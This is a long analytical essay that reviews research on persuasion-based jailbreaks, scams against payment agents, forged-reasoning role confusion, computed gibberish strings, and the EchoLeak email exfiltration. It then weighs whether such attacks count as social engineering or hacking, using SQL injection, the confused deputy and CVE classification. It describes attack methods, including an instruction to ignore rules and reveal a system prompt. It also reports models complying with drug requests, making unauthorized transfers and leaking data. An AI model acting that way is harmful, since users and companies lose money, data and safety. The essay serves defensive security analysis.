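Beliefs formed during a conversation are especially hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a change of context easily changes what a model believes, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an invitation to role-play. An observer may be unable to tell whether a model has changed its beliefs or is playing a role. The second premise is therefore unproven, and Smolin and Wilder's results make it harder to defend for the most capable models. Nobody yet has a method for determining whether a model believed a particular lie.

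### What a defender needs to know

Some critics would object to saying that models have beliefs, whatever the experiments showed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the kinds of intentions their outputs would need to mean anything. Even if an agent's outputs are meaningless, it can still move money by making a bank transfer.

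To classify an attack, anyone defending a system can therefore use a weaker notion of deception, which requires only that a false statement change the model's decision in the way it would if the model believed the statement. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes something, whether or not it really does.

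A false credential fits the description of deception well, and a defender can test whether a particular case does. Suppose a model refuses a question about a drug, then answers once the user claims to be a doctor. The medical vocabulary alone might have caused the change, so the defender should also try a message with the same vocabulary but no claim. If the model is responding to the claim itself, the claim should still work when translated into another language. It should stop working if the user admits to being a student, and it should get answers to medical questions but not to questions about picking locks. A receptionist who believed an impostor would behave in much the same way, and in both cases it would help to check the credential with someone other than the person presenting it.

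None of this applies to the meaningless string, which makes no statement that a defender could check or a model could act on as if it were true. Even if models had beliefs exactly like human beliefs, using the string would not be deception, because it gives no evidence of anything, just as Andrew's drug doesn't. It might still count as manipulation on accounts that define manipulation as bypassing reason, if it bypasses whatever normally decides the model's answer.

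A bare command hidden in a CV is a less clear case of deception, because a command is not a statement. But Mahon notes that people can deceive by issuing commands, and the model may act as though the command came from the recruiter. The defender could plainly label the same command as the applicant's words. If the model still obeys, a mistake about who wrote it can't explain why.

The weaker notion is too broad on its own. A website that asks visitors to tick a box confirming that they are adults will admit a child who ticks it, as if it believed the child, but few people would say the child had deceived the website. Bennett's condition excludes this case, as it does the thermostat, because one simple rule explains everything the box does. The requirement that the target have discretion, one of the four elements of social engineering, also excludes it.

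Some definitions of manipulation avoid this question by describing what the manipulator does. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. Someone who lies to a model about who they are does this, whatever happens inside the model. Definitions based on pressure are harder to apply to models. Nagging works on parents because they lose some peace and quiet each time they refuse, but it is not clear what a model loses by refusing for the hundredth time.

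### The deceived and the wronged

When a clerk pays a forged invoice, the forger deceives the clerk but takes the employer's money. The employer's complaint is that the forger obtained money the company never owed, and that complaint would be equally valid if the clerk had been daydreaming and formed no belief about the invoice. If an AI agent pays the invoice instead, whether it believed the invoice was genuine affects how the forger got the money, but not whether the forger wronged the company.

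The forger may also have lied to a person. Mahon holds that nobody can lie to a robot, but he accepts that people can lie to other people through a machine, for instance by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. A forger who expects a manager to see the payment in the accounts and believe it settled a real debt is lying to the manager through the agent. This argument is weaker if the forger expects that no human will ever look, and fraud law has needed separate rules for that situation.

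Deceiving a model and wronging someone can also each happen without the other. The journalists fooled Claudius with Anthropic's consent, so they arguably wronged nobody. Somebody who uses a meaningless string to extract instructions for a weapon doesn't deceive the model, but still wrongs the people the weapon is meant for.

The employer does have a practical reason to care why the clerk paid. If the clerk believed a forgery, the employer should provide a way to verify invoices, but if the clerk took a bribe, the employer should replace the clerk. Likewise, a company whose agent paid a false invoice should start checking invoices against its own orders. That check would not stop an attacker who used a string of text to make the agent ignore it.

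## What experiments show about how the attacks work

If manipulating a model is like deceiving a person, the tactics that work on people should also work on models. Researchers can test this by sending a model the same request thousands of times, with and without flattery, a claim of authority or a deadline. They can also test inputs that would have no effect on a person, and some of those make models break their rules too.

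### Persuasion techniques from psychology

This line of research began when Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, took 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests with them. The techniques ranged from honest ones, such as citing evidence, to dishonest ones, such as misrepresentation. Given ten trials, the method got past the safeguards of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than 92% of the time. A GPT-4 judge rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. The rewritten requests differed from the originals in many ways besides the persuasion, so the success rate doesn't show how much persuasion contributed.

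*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of persuasion better. The team included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose seven principles of influence come from research on people. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse. They paired each message that used a principle with a control message of similar length, tone and context that did not. For authority, the user said that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI.

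The researchers ran 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each combination of request, principle and version, and had another language model judge whether each reply complied. GPT-4o mini complied in 33.3% of conversations with the control messages and 72.0% of those with the persuasive ones.

That is a very large effect, but it may overstate how persuadable models are. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average gain fell from about 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion made a difference in only half the conversations, because in the other half the model already refused or complied nearly every time.

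In the drug half of the experiment, the control messages all made the same request, but compliance ranged from under 1% to almost 100% depending on the surrounding text. Supposedly neutral wording could therefore change the model's answer as much as persuasion did.

The follow-up study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers left out the requests for insults and asked about six regulated substances in 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

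The table shows compliance with the control message and then with the persuasive one, rounded to whole percentages.

| Principle | What the persuasive message used | Insult, 2025 | Drug, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | An easier request of the same kind, made first | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
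| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | Family or a shared identity | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |

The newer models resisted more, but compliance still rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Sometimes a model's written reasoning identified the tactic, for example as an attempt by the user to "butter me up". Meincke and colleagues compare this to how people become harder to persuade once they recognize what the persuader is doing.

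The 16-point figure can't be generalized to all dangerous requests, because the researchers ran a pilot and chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This made an effect easier to detect, but leaves open whether persuasion would help with requests that a model almost always refuses.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* overstates the result when it says that a persuasive prompt more than doubled the odds of compliance, which was true in 2025 but not in the follow-up. The article also gives the most striking single example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was "your sister" instead of an unknown woman. Both versions of the prompt cast the model as a chemistry student, so the sister was the student's. The example fits the view that an attacker can manipulate the character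 a model is playing, whatever the model itself believes.

In the 2025 experiment, the user claimed an expert's endorsement, and in the 2026 experiment, the expert was a character in a short scene. Neither tested a user who falsely claims to be an expert, such as a doctor. That tactic is similar, but these results don't show how often it would work.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often three small models gave way under pressure on factual questions. It compared its standard script with 12 new ones by two different writers. The models gave way less often with the new scripts, by 13 to 29 points on average. A study that tests one message for each kind of influence may therefore be measuring the effect of that message more than the effect of the kind of influence.

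### A technique that works on some models and backfires on others

Cialdini also studied the door-in-the-face technique, in which somebody makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked only for the smaller one. Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect.

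In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested whether nine commercial models were more likely to grant a small request after refusing a larger one. Each of the 60 small requests asked for one negative opinion about a real institution. The large version asked the model to rank every institution of that type, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan ran each small request ten times per model, both on its own and after the model had refused the large version.

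The technique made some models more compliant and others less. Claude Opus 5 granted 29.3% of the small requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the large one. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant, by 14 to 26 percentage points. But Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less compliant, by 16 to 23 points, and the remaining two models barely changed. All seven of Cialdini's principles had made Haiku 4.5 more compliant, so a model can respond like a person to one technique but not to another.

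The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems that models differ from humans. Jordan notes that the technique also backfires on people when the first request is excessive or illegitimate, and a demand to insult everyone who disagrees might qualify. All nine models also matched the human pattern in another way. Their compliance rose less after they refused an unrelated large request than after they refused a larger version of the request that followed, as expected if the retreat itself matters.

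Answering a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution made every model less likely to grant the request that followed, by about 18 points overall. In the commitment experiments, an earlier answer made models more likely to comply, but there the earlier request resembled the prohibited one.

Jordan also tried door-in-the-face as a jailbreak, on requests that six of the models had refused in public tests, and none of the six became significantly more compliant. Changing the request worked far better. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then consistently answered 263 of them. This resembles the honest rewording, except that the new request is for less.

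*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models directly with people, using online debates in which the person who started the discussion had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The strongest cues were the same for models and people. Among the other cues, people were swayed more by new content and assertive language, and models by formatting and by how closely the reply kept to the topic. Models also gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than people did. If that holds for agents, a forged letterhead might work better on a model than an emotional story, but judging an argument in a debate is very different from deciding whether to pay an invoice.

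### Scams with and without commands

An attacker can use a story and a command together. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found in *SoK* that prompt injections usually combine several techniques. Their classification has six mechanisms, and the reason given for complying is only one of them.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an attacker adds commands to a scam. In this study, mentioned earlier, the attacker can only talk to the agent from outside. The agent manages a simulated user's affairs and has access to payments, passwords, contacts and other tools. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, might pose as the user's mother with a medical emergency, asking first for parking money and later for much more. The researchers based the scripts on real fraud cases and consulted anti-fraud specialists. In a second version, the attacker's messages also contained direct orders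 to ignore the safety rules and make the transfer.

D4, the study's attack success rate, is the percentage of tasks in which the agent made an unauthorized transfer or leaked credentials. The researchers calculated it from records of the agent's tool use, so an agent's promises to be careful didn't count. There were 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English. The table gives D4 for five of the 11 models.

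| Model | Chinese, scam only | Chinese, with injection | English, scam only | English, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

He and colleagues conclude that resisting social engineering and resisting technical attacks are "two orthogonal capability dimensions", meaning that how well a model does at one should not predict how well it does at the other. The two OpenAI models were the best at resisting plain scams in Chinese, but adding commands made GPT-6 more than twice as vulnerable and GPT-5.4 almost four times as vulnerable. Opus 4.6 became less vulnerable, apparently because it detected the commands and then treated everything else with more suspicion.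 A person would probably react like Opus and become suspicious if someone posing as a mother started issuing orders about safety rules.

This result counts against OpenAI's claim that prompt injection is a type of social engineering. If it were just another form of deception, models that are good at spotting deception should cope with it reasonably well. Adding safety instructions to GPT-5.4's system prompt gave similar evidence. In English, the instructions cut the success rate of plain scams from 43.1% to 16.3%, but that of scams with injection only from 72.5% to 70.6%.

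The study does not support the claim that the two abilities are fully independent, though. It has no condition with injected commands but no scam, so it does not measure how well a model resists injection alone. In Chinese, the four models that fell for plain scams most often were also the four that did worst with injection. Some of that overlap is inevitable because both conditions contain the scam, but it is not what one would expect if the abilities were unrelated. The safety instructions also reduced GPT-5.4's failures under injection in Chinese from 68.8% to 45.0%.

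Separate abilities to resist two attacks are also weak evidence that the attacks belong to separate categories. The rate at which GPT-5.4 fell for scams was 25 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese, about the same as the increase that injection caused for GPT-6, yet English and Chinese scams are the same kind of attack. Similarly, a bank clerk can be good at spotting forged signatures and bad at recognizing an impostor on the telephone, though forgery and impersonation are both forms of deception.

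Injection raised the success rate for most models but usually reduced the average loss. For Qwen3-8B, the loss per task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. He and colleagues explain that a scam builds up from small payments to large ones, whereas an injected command tends to produce either a quick small payment or a refusal. Each step of a scam benefits from the agent having accepted the earlier ones, and a command interrupts that sequence.

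### Mistaking who is speaking

A command from an outsider works only if the model treats it as coming from someone entitled to give orders. The markers around a passage assign it a role, such as a user's message, the model's own reasoning or a tool's result. But in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models rely more on the passage's style than on its markers, and they call the resulting mistakes role confusion.

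Their main experiment used forged reasoning. They had a language model imitate the style of the target model's reasoning and write a passage concluding that a prohibited request was allowed, then put the passage in the user's message. They tried this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The requests almost never succeeded without the forged passage, but with it they succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and 17 to 52% of the time on the other three, which were from the GPT-5 family.

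Absurd justifications, such as one based on the user's clothing, worked 60% of the time, almost as often as plausible ones (63%). A person would find the absurd ones suspicious, but the models seem to have processed the conclusion as if it were the result of their own earlier reasoning.

When Ye and colleagues had another model rephrase the forged reasoning to make the same argument without its characteristic style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. This result applies only to forged reasoning, so it doesn't mean that rewriting web pages would stop most prompt injections.

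To check that the models took the forgery for their own thinking, the researchers tested open models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text marked as different roles, so the probes could learn only what the markers change. In a test conversation, the probes gave passages in a reasoning style an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning, even when the markers attributed them to the user. The forgeries scored higher as reasoning than the models' genuine reasoning did, at 79% against 68%.

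The same explanation seems to fit ordinary prompt injection. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarize, and varied only the framing around the command. Some versions stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the command's success rate rose from 2% when the model registered it least strongly as the user's words to 70% when the model registered it most strongly that way.

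That is good evidence that role confusion helps these attacks succeed, but the researchers could use probes only on models whose internals they could inspect, and the four they chose are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A paper that Willison described in August 2026 provides some indirect evidence about commercial models. Its researchers took encrypted reasoning about leaking data from one model and passed it to another, which became much more likely to follow the instructions inside. The attack stopped working after they reported it to the companies.

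Role confusion has partial parallels in human life. Employees obey fraudulent emails because they sound like the boss, and falsely stating that the user wrote something is ordinary impersonation. It is harder to find a human equivalent for forged reasoning. People can misremember where they got an idea, but they don't read a stranger's letter and mistake it for their own thoughts because it is written in a similar style to their own.

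### Strings that mean nothing to people

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published a method for computing meaningless strings that get past a model's refusals. It is uncertain how well the original method works. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), researchers have reported success rates from 23.7% to 88% on the same model, Llama 2. In the paper's own tests on the newer Gemma and Llama 3.1, the strings did little better than asking directly, probably in part because developers now train models to resist them.

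Unreadable text still works in other ways. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes random-looking text, found by an automated search, that got harmful biology questions past the classifiers protecting Anthropic's models and GPT-5. The search cost $330 for Anthropic's classifiers and $210 for OpenAI's. The gibberish worked on the classifier, which only scores text and can't be drawn into a conversation, so the comparison with deceiving a person is even weaker than usual.

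### Human susceptibility or a resemblance

Meincke and colleagues think models learned their susceptibility to persuasion from people. In the text that models train on, people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments, so a model learns that compliance tends to follow such cues. Human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers, which strengthens the habit. The researchers call this behaviour "parahuman" and say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

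The scam study offers some support. He and colleagues also had language models design scams and tried them on Qwen3-8B. Scams from the best of these models succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the scripts based on real fraud. The machine-made scams tended to ask for too much too soon and lacked an emotional hook. Apparently the same features that convince people also made the scams work on the model.

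Dark patterns, website designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend, give a similar result. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found that dark patterns steered every agent it tested. The leading agents completed over 99% of the same tasks when the researchers removed the patterns, so the designs were responsible. *SusBench* (2025) compared five agents with 29 people and found that the two groups avoided dark patterns about equally well overall.

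Models and people may instead behave similarly for different reasons. A person may accept a preselected extra charge through inattention, while an agent may accept it because that is the shortest way to finish the purchase. We can't tell from equal rates which explanation is right. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues found effects about ten times as large as those typical of experiments on people, which also suggests that the causes may differ.

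Commitment, the strongest principle in both of their studies, can be explained without human psychology. After a model answers an easier request, its answer becomes part of the text it must continue, which makes another answer of the same kind likely. Ye and colleagues point out that a model treats text marked as its own output as reliable and continues from it. An experiment could help separate this explanation from a psychological one by presenting the earlier answer as another assistant's. People generally don't feel bound by someone else's commitment, so if the effect remained large, that would suggest the model was continuing a pattern.

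Jordan gives a related explanation for door-in-the-face, which is that the model stays consistent with what it has already written. It can grant a milder version of a request without contradicting itself if its refusal objected only to the extreme parts, but not if it rejected the whole subject. This would help explain why models from different companies react differently even though they learned from much the same human writing. But the tendency could still have human origins, because people also want to appear consistent, and developers may have strengthened or weakened that trait in later training.

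*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) examined two reasons for agreeing with a group: thinking that the others know better, and wanting to fit in. Four of the six models conformed more when votes were public, which suggests something like wanting to fit in. The results also suggest that a model's internal state can differ between the two kinds of conformity even when its behaviour is the same, so looking inside models may eventually help to tell them apart. If one model can conform for two different reasons, similar behaviour in a model and a person is poor evidence of a shared cause.

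The two readings are partly compatible. A model could learn from human writing that praise often comes before a favour, and act accordingly, without having anything like the pleasure of being praised. Its susceptibility would then come from people but work through a different mechanism. The human mechanisms are themselves disputed. After five decades, psychologists still disagree about whether door-in-the-face works through guilt, a sense of obligation or something else.

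Learning from human text is the more convincing explanation for why persuasion and scams work on models, because the same techniques work on people and the effects appear in models from several companies. It only partly explains role confusion. People also judge speakers by style, but how well forged reasoning works depends on how developers arrange a model's text into roles. Learning from human text doesn't explain the computed strings at all, since no human writing shows people being persuaded by gibberish.

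## Hacking as a technical notion

If human psychology can't explain why a computed string works, "hacking" seems a better word for using one. But security specialists use the word in a narrow and a broad sense, and the broad sense includes many things unrelated to computers.

### The narrow and the broad sense

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use. The CVE Program, which assigns identification numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities, defines the term more fully in *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The weakness must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning roughly that data leaks, data becomes unreliable or a system stops working. It must also let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

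An exploit is the input or action that uses the flaw. Thomas Dullien, then a security researcher at Google, complained in the talk *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability* (2018) that practitioners understand the term only intuitively, which leads to "muddled thinking about mitigations".

In the narrow sense, hacking means using an exploit to cross a security boundary that the system should enforce, such as the one between a visitor's account and an administrator's.

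The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the word much more broadly. *The Big Idea* (2023), his short essay about his book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), describes a hack as "something a system permits, but that is unanticipated and unwanted by its designers". By this definition, the tax code is a system whose loopholes are vulnerabilities, tax avoidance strategies are exploits, and accountants are hackers. Airline passengers who take flights only to collect miles are hackers too.

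Most jailbreaks are hacks in this sense, because the model permits an answer that its developer did not want. "Unanticipated" fits a little loosely, since developers now expect jailbreaks, though not the particular wording. *A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)* (2023) quotes the book's formal definition, which also requires that the hack come "at the expense of someone else", so getting a chatbot to write a rude limerick might not qualify.

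Deciding whether jailbreaking is hacking or social engineering requires the narrow sense of hacking, though, because the broad sense covers both. Schneier also finds hacks "against our cognitive functions", which would make fooling a clerk a hack as well.

### How SQL injection works, and why its cure does not carry over

SQL injection is a clear case of hacking in the narrow sense. Willison named prompt injection after it, and many security professionals assume the two are alike. David C calls the comparison dangerous in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre dated 8 December 2025.

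SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website asks customers for their surname and looks up their orders. The website's program puts whatever the visitor typed between quotation marks and inserts it into a command to find that customer's orders. The database treats the text inside the quotation marks as data and the rest as part of the command. If a visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early, and the database reads the text after it as part of the command. That text might ask for every customer's orders. The database has worked correctly, but the program has passed it a command that the shop never wrote.

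Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so anything in the blank can only be a name to search for. If a visitor types a quotation mark and a command, the database searches for a customer whose surname is that text and finds nobody. The programmer doesn't need to recognize attacks or guess what form they will take.

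Websites were slow to adopt the fix. David C writes that the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had dealt with the risk, and are now rare on websites. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organizations that lost data in the meantime.

The job applicant's CV seems to pose the same problem. The recruiter's software sends the model an instruction to score the CV against the requirements, followed by the CV's text. If the model follows the applicant's hidden order to approve the CV, it has treated data as a command.

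But a model has no equivalent of the blank. A database settles what the command is before it handles the data, whereas a model predicts each token from the whole sequence, including the CV. Developers can mark the CV as data, but the experiments on role confusion showed how unreliable such marking is. David C lists marking among the approaches researchers are trying, along with detecting injections and training models to prioritise genuine instructions. All of these try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, so they can make an attack less likely to work but can't make it impossible, as a parameterised query does.

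MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a list of software weaknesses, contains a partial exception. In its example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two entries in the list, which the user identifies by number. An attacker adds a request for a pirate-style poem about a parrot after one of the numbers. The suggested fix is to reject any input that isn't an entry number. This works as well as a parameterised query, because an entry number can't contain an instruction. It doesn't help the recruiter, whose software has to accept ordinary prose.

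In the same entry, MITRE rates cleaning up users' input as highly effective. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. MITRE's rating is reasonable for input such as entry numbers, but David C's warning is more relevant to CVs and emails.

Developers can also put the protection outside the model. David C recommends ordinary, predictable software that limits what the system can do, and likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't forward the owner's sales figures however convincing the email was. As The Record notes, the idea would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The rule also wouldn't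 help the recruiter much, since the harm is a misleading score and a model needs no special privileges to write one.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of the model as a confused deputy and stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection. The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

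Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging information to it. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

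Hardy does not blame the programmer who wrote the code for debugging output, which was correct until the engineers added the permission. Checking file names would not have been a good fix, because users sometimes had legitimate reasons to write to other directories, and somebody would have had to update the check for every new sensitive file. The compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from the company, but no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

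Hardy's solution was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler this key instead of the output file's name. A user without a key to the billing records couldn't direct the compiler to them.

An assistant that reads its owner's email is in a similar position when it uses the owner's authority to follow instructions in a stranger's message. But Hardy's compiler never confused its two sources of authority, because separate parts of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging information. It only lacked a way to pass that distinction on. A model may mistake the stranger's words for the owner's, so asking it to state whose authority it is using wouldn't help. David C therefore has good reason to call models "inherently confusable". Capabilities can still limit the damage if ordinary software, and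 not the model, decides which ones the model holds while it reads a stranger's message.

The original confused deputy was flawed software rather than a victim of social engineering, although the word "deputy" suggests an employee and Hardy imagines the compiler making a request "by the authority vested in me by my invoker". The user did not deceive the compiler. The file name was real, and the compiler had no discretion, since anyone who typed the same name would have got the same result.

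A language model resembles a deceived employee when it acts on a stranger's email about an invented meeting and authorization, because a less convincing story might have failed. It is more like the compiler when a bare command in a CV works. The deputy comparison explains where the power to do harm comes from but not how the attacker got hold of it, so it doesn't show whether an attack is hacking or social engineering. It is more useful for deciding what to repair. Hardy traced the loss to the permission the engineers had added, and an employer who lets customers fill in a clerk's payment slips has made much the same mistake.

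### How security registers file the attacks

Several public registers already classify these attacks, and MITRE maintains three of them. Its CWE list describes types of hardware and software weakness, and the version that MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced in October contained 956 types. ATLAS, the source of the jailbreak entry mentioned earlier, catalogues what attackers do to AI systems. The CVE list records vulnerabilities in particular products.

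MITRE classifies prompt injection as a type of command injection in its CWE list, although David C objects to that comparison. It attributes the weakness to the way a product builds its prompts, which leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's directives from other input. MITRE adds in a note that jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause and belong under a different weakness, but it does not name one. The entry may therefore not cover indirect prompt injection, the form that now gets the most attention.

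In *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, an overview from April 2026, MITRE concedes that it is still difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. MITRE also considers the distinction between control and data less fundamental than AI specialists do, because its list describes insecure behaviour, whatever the cause. That is sensible for a catalogue, but a developer still needs the distinction to determine whether a complete fix exists.

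The ATLAS entry is less informative about how an attack works. MITRE groups role-play, fictional framing and computed strings together, along with changing the numbers a model learned in training, which involves no conversation. OWASP's lists rank risks, and its separate list for AI agents begins with "agent goal hijack", which Tenable (2025) explains as attackers manipulating an agent's core objectives. An attacker could do that with a lie or a string of gibberish.

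EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of a specific attack on the CVE list. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how one specially written email could make Copilot leak data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. The email evaded both a Microsoft classifier for detecting such attacks and a protection that removed links. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which planted instructions make the model look up private data and put it in the address of a link to the attacker's server. The security group Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June.

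In the CVE record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft describes the vulnerability as "Ai command injection". An earlier copy of the record, ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists its category as command injection, while the current version lists the broader category of injection. Neither uses the category for prompt injection, although MITRE had added it in November 2024.

The record is good evidence that Microsoft considered EchoLeak a flaw in its product, since Microsoft assigns CVE numbers for its own software. Under the CVE Program's rules, others should normally accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists. The record doesn't show that anyone suffered an attack, and the US agency that assessed EchoLeak in June 2025 recorded no exploitation. The record also doesn't rule out social engineering, because the CVE definition doesn't address whether the attacker lied, and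 being too easy to fool can be a flaw in a product.

The category on a record proves even less. In early December 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 32 vulnerabilities under MITRE's prompt injection entry. One is in IBM's operating system IBM i, where a faulty call to a software library lets a user gain administrator privileges. The description doesn't mention a language model, so the category is probably a mistake. Another is in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product whose users could tell its assistant to ignore its rules and reveal the hidden system prompt. Many people would call this a jailbreak because the user overrides the developer's instructions, but MITRE notes that jailbreaks may belong elsewhere.

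Some specialists think that models should hardly ever get CVE numbers. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to the database in an SQL injection, which works as designed while the application around it fails to control what reaches it. According to CVE Board minutes, the program's AI working group also found that most issues arise in applications. But an Amazon record in CIRCL's list suggests that the danger can also depend on the model. It describes a flaw in the programming tool Kiro Web that let planted content run commands in a customer's workspace when the tool used certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon could still repair the application, as NVIDIA would recommend.

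### The missing specification

The main objection to calling jailbreaks exploits is that an exploit presupposes a specification, an account of what the system should and shouldn't do. In slides on attacks that corrupt a program's memory, Dullien (2011) explains that the programmer defines a set of valid states, which don't include running an attacker's code. Corrupting the memory puts the program into a state that nobody designed, and its normal operations then turn one absurd state into another. Dullien calls this a weird machine, and it is weird only in comparison with the machine the programmer intended.

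A language model has no comparable set of valid states. It can process any sequence of tokens, and it answers a jailbreak by the same calculation as a request for a recipe. NVIDIA writes that in a jailbreak the model "applies its parameters as trained". The model's refusals are learned tendencies without an exact boundary. They can vary between attempts, so MITRE advises developers to run the same test several times. If a model refuses a question 199 times and answers it once, its behaviour alone can't show whether the answer was a violation.

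One reply is that the specification doesn't have to be inside the model. Developers publish rules about what their models may not do, and classifiers turn some of those rules into decisions to block or allow. The CVE definition allows the policy to be implicit, and another entry in MITRE's overview uses the "intended security, content, or privacy policy" as the standard for a model's output. A conventional program with a memory flaw also does exactly what its code specifies, and people call this behavior a flaw because the programmer intended something else.

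This reply works well for agents. The EchoLeak email broke the rule that outsiders may not read a company's private data. That rule is much older than Copilot, and we can see that the email broke it without studying how Copilot learned to refuse requests.

The reply is weaker when a chatbot gives a forbidden answer. Published rules are written in ordinary language and leave room for dispute, as when Anthropic and Moussouris disagreed about Claude Fable 5. A rule about content also might not be a security policy. The CVE Program does not want CVE numbers assigned where there is no security impact, and its examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a system becoming less available and other violations of security policy. A chatbot that explains how to make a drug gives the user information, but not necessarily access to anything on the system.

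Classifiers apply an exact threshold and block whatever scores above it. But the threshold only approximates the developer's rule, so harmful text can score below it and get through without the software malfunctioning. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past a detector is normally not a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A developer's promise to block dangerous biology questions is probably too general to count as such a claim.

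### The five test cases

The table applies both senses of hacking to the test cases. For Schneier's sense, it counts as permitted anything the model or agent lets people do.

| Case | Boundary the system should enforce | Hack in the narrow sense | Hack in Schneier's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credential | Unclear unless something verifies credentials | Doubtful | Yes, though it involves a lie |
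| Hidden instruction | Outsiders may not direct the agent | Yes | Yes |
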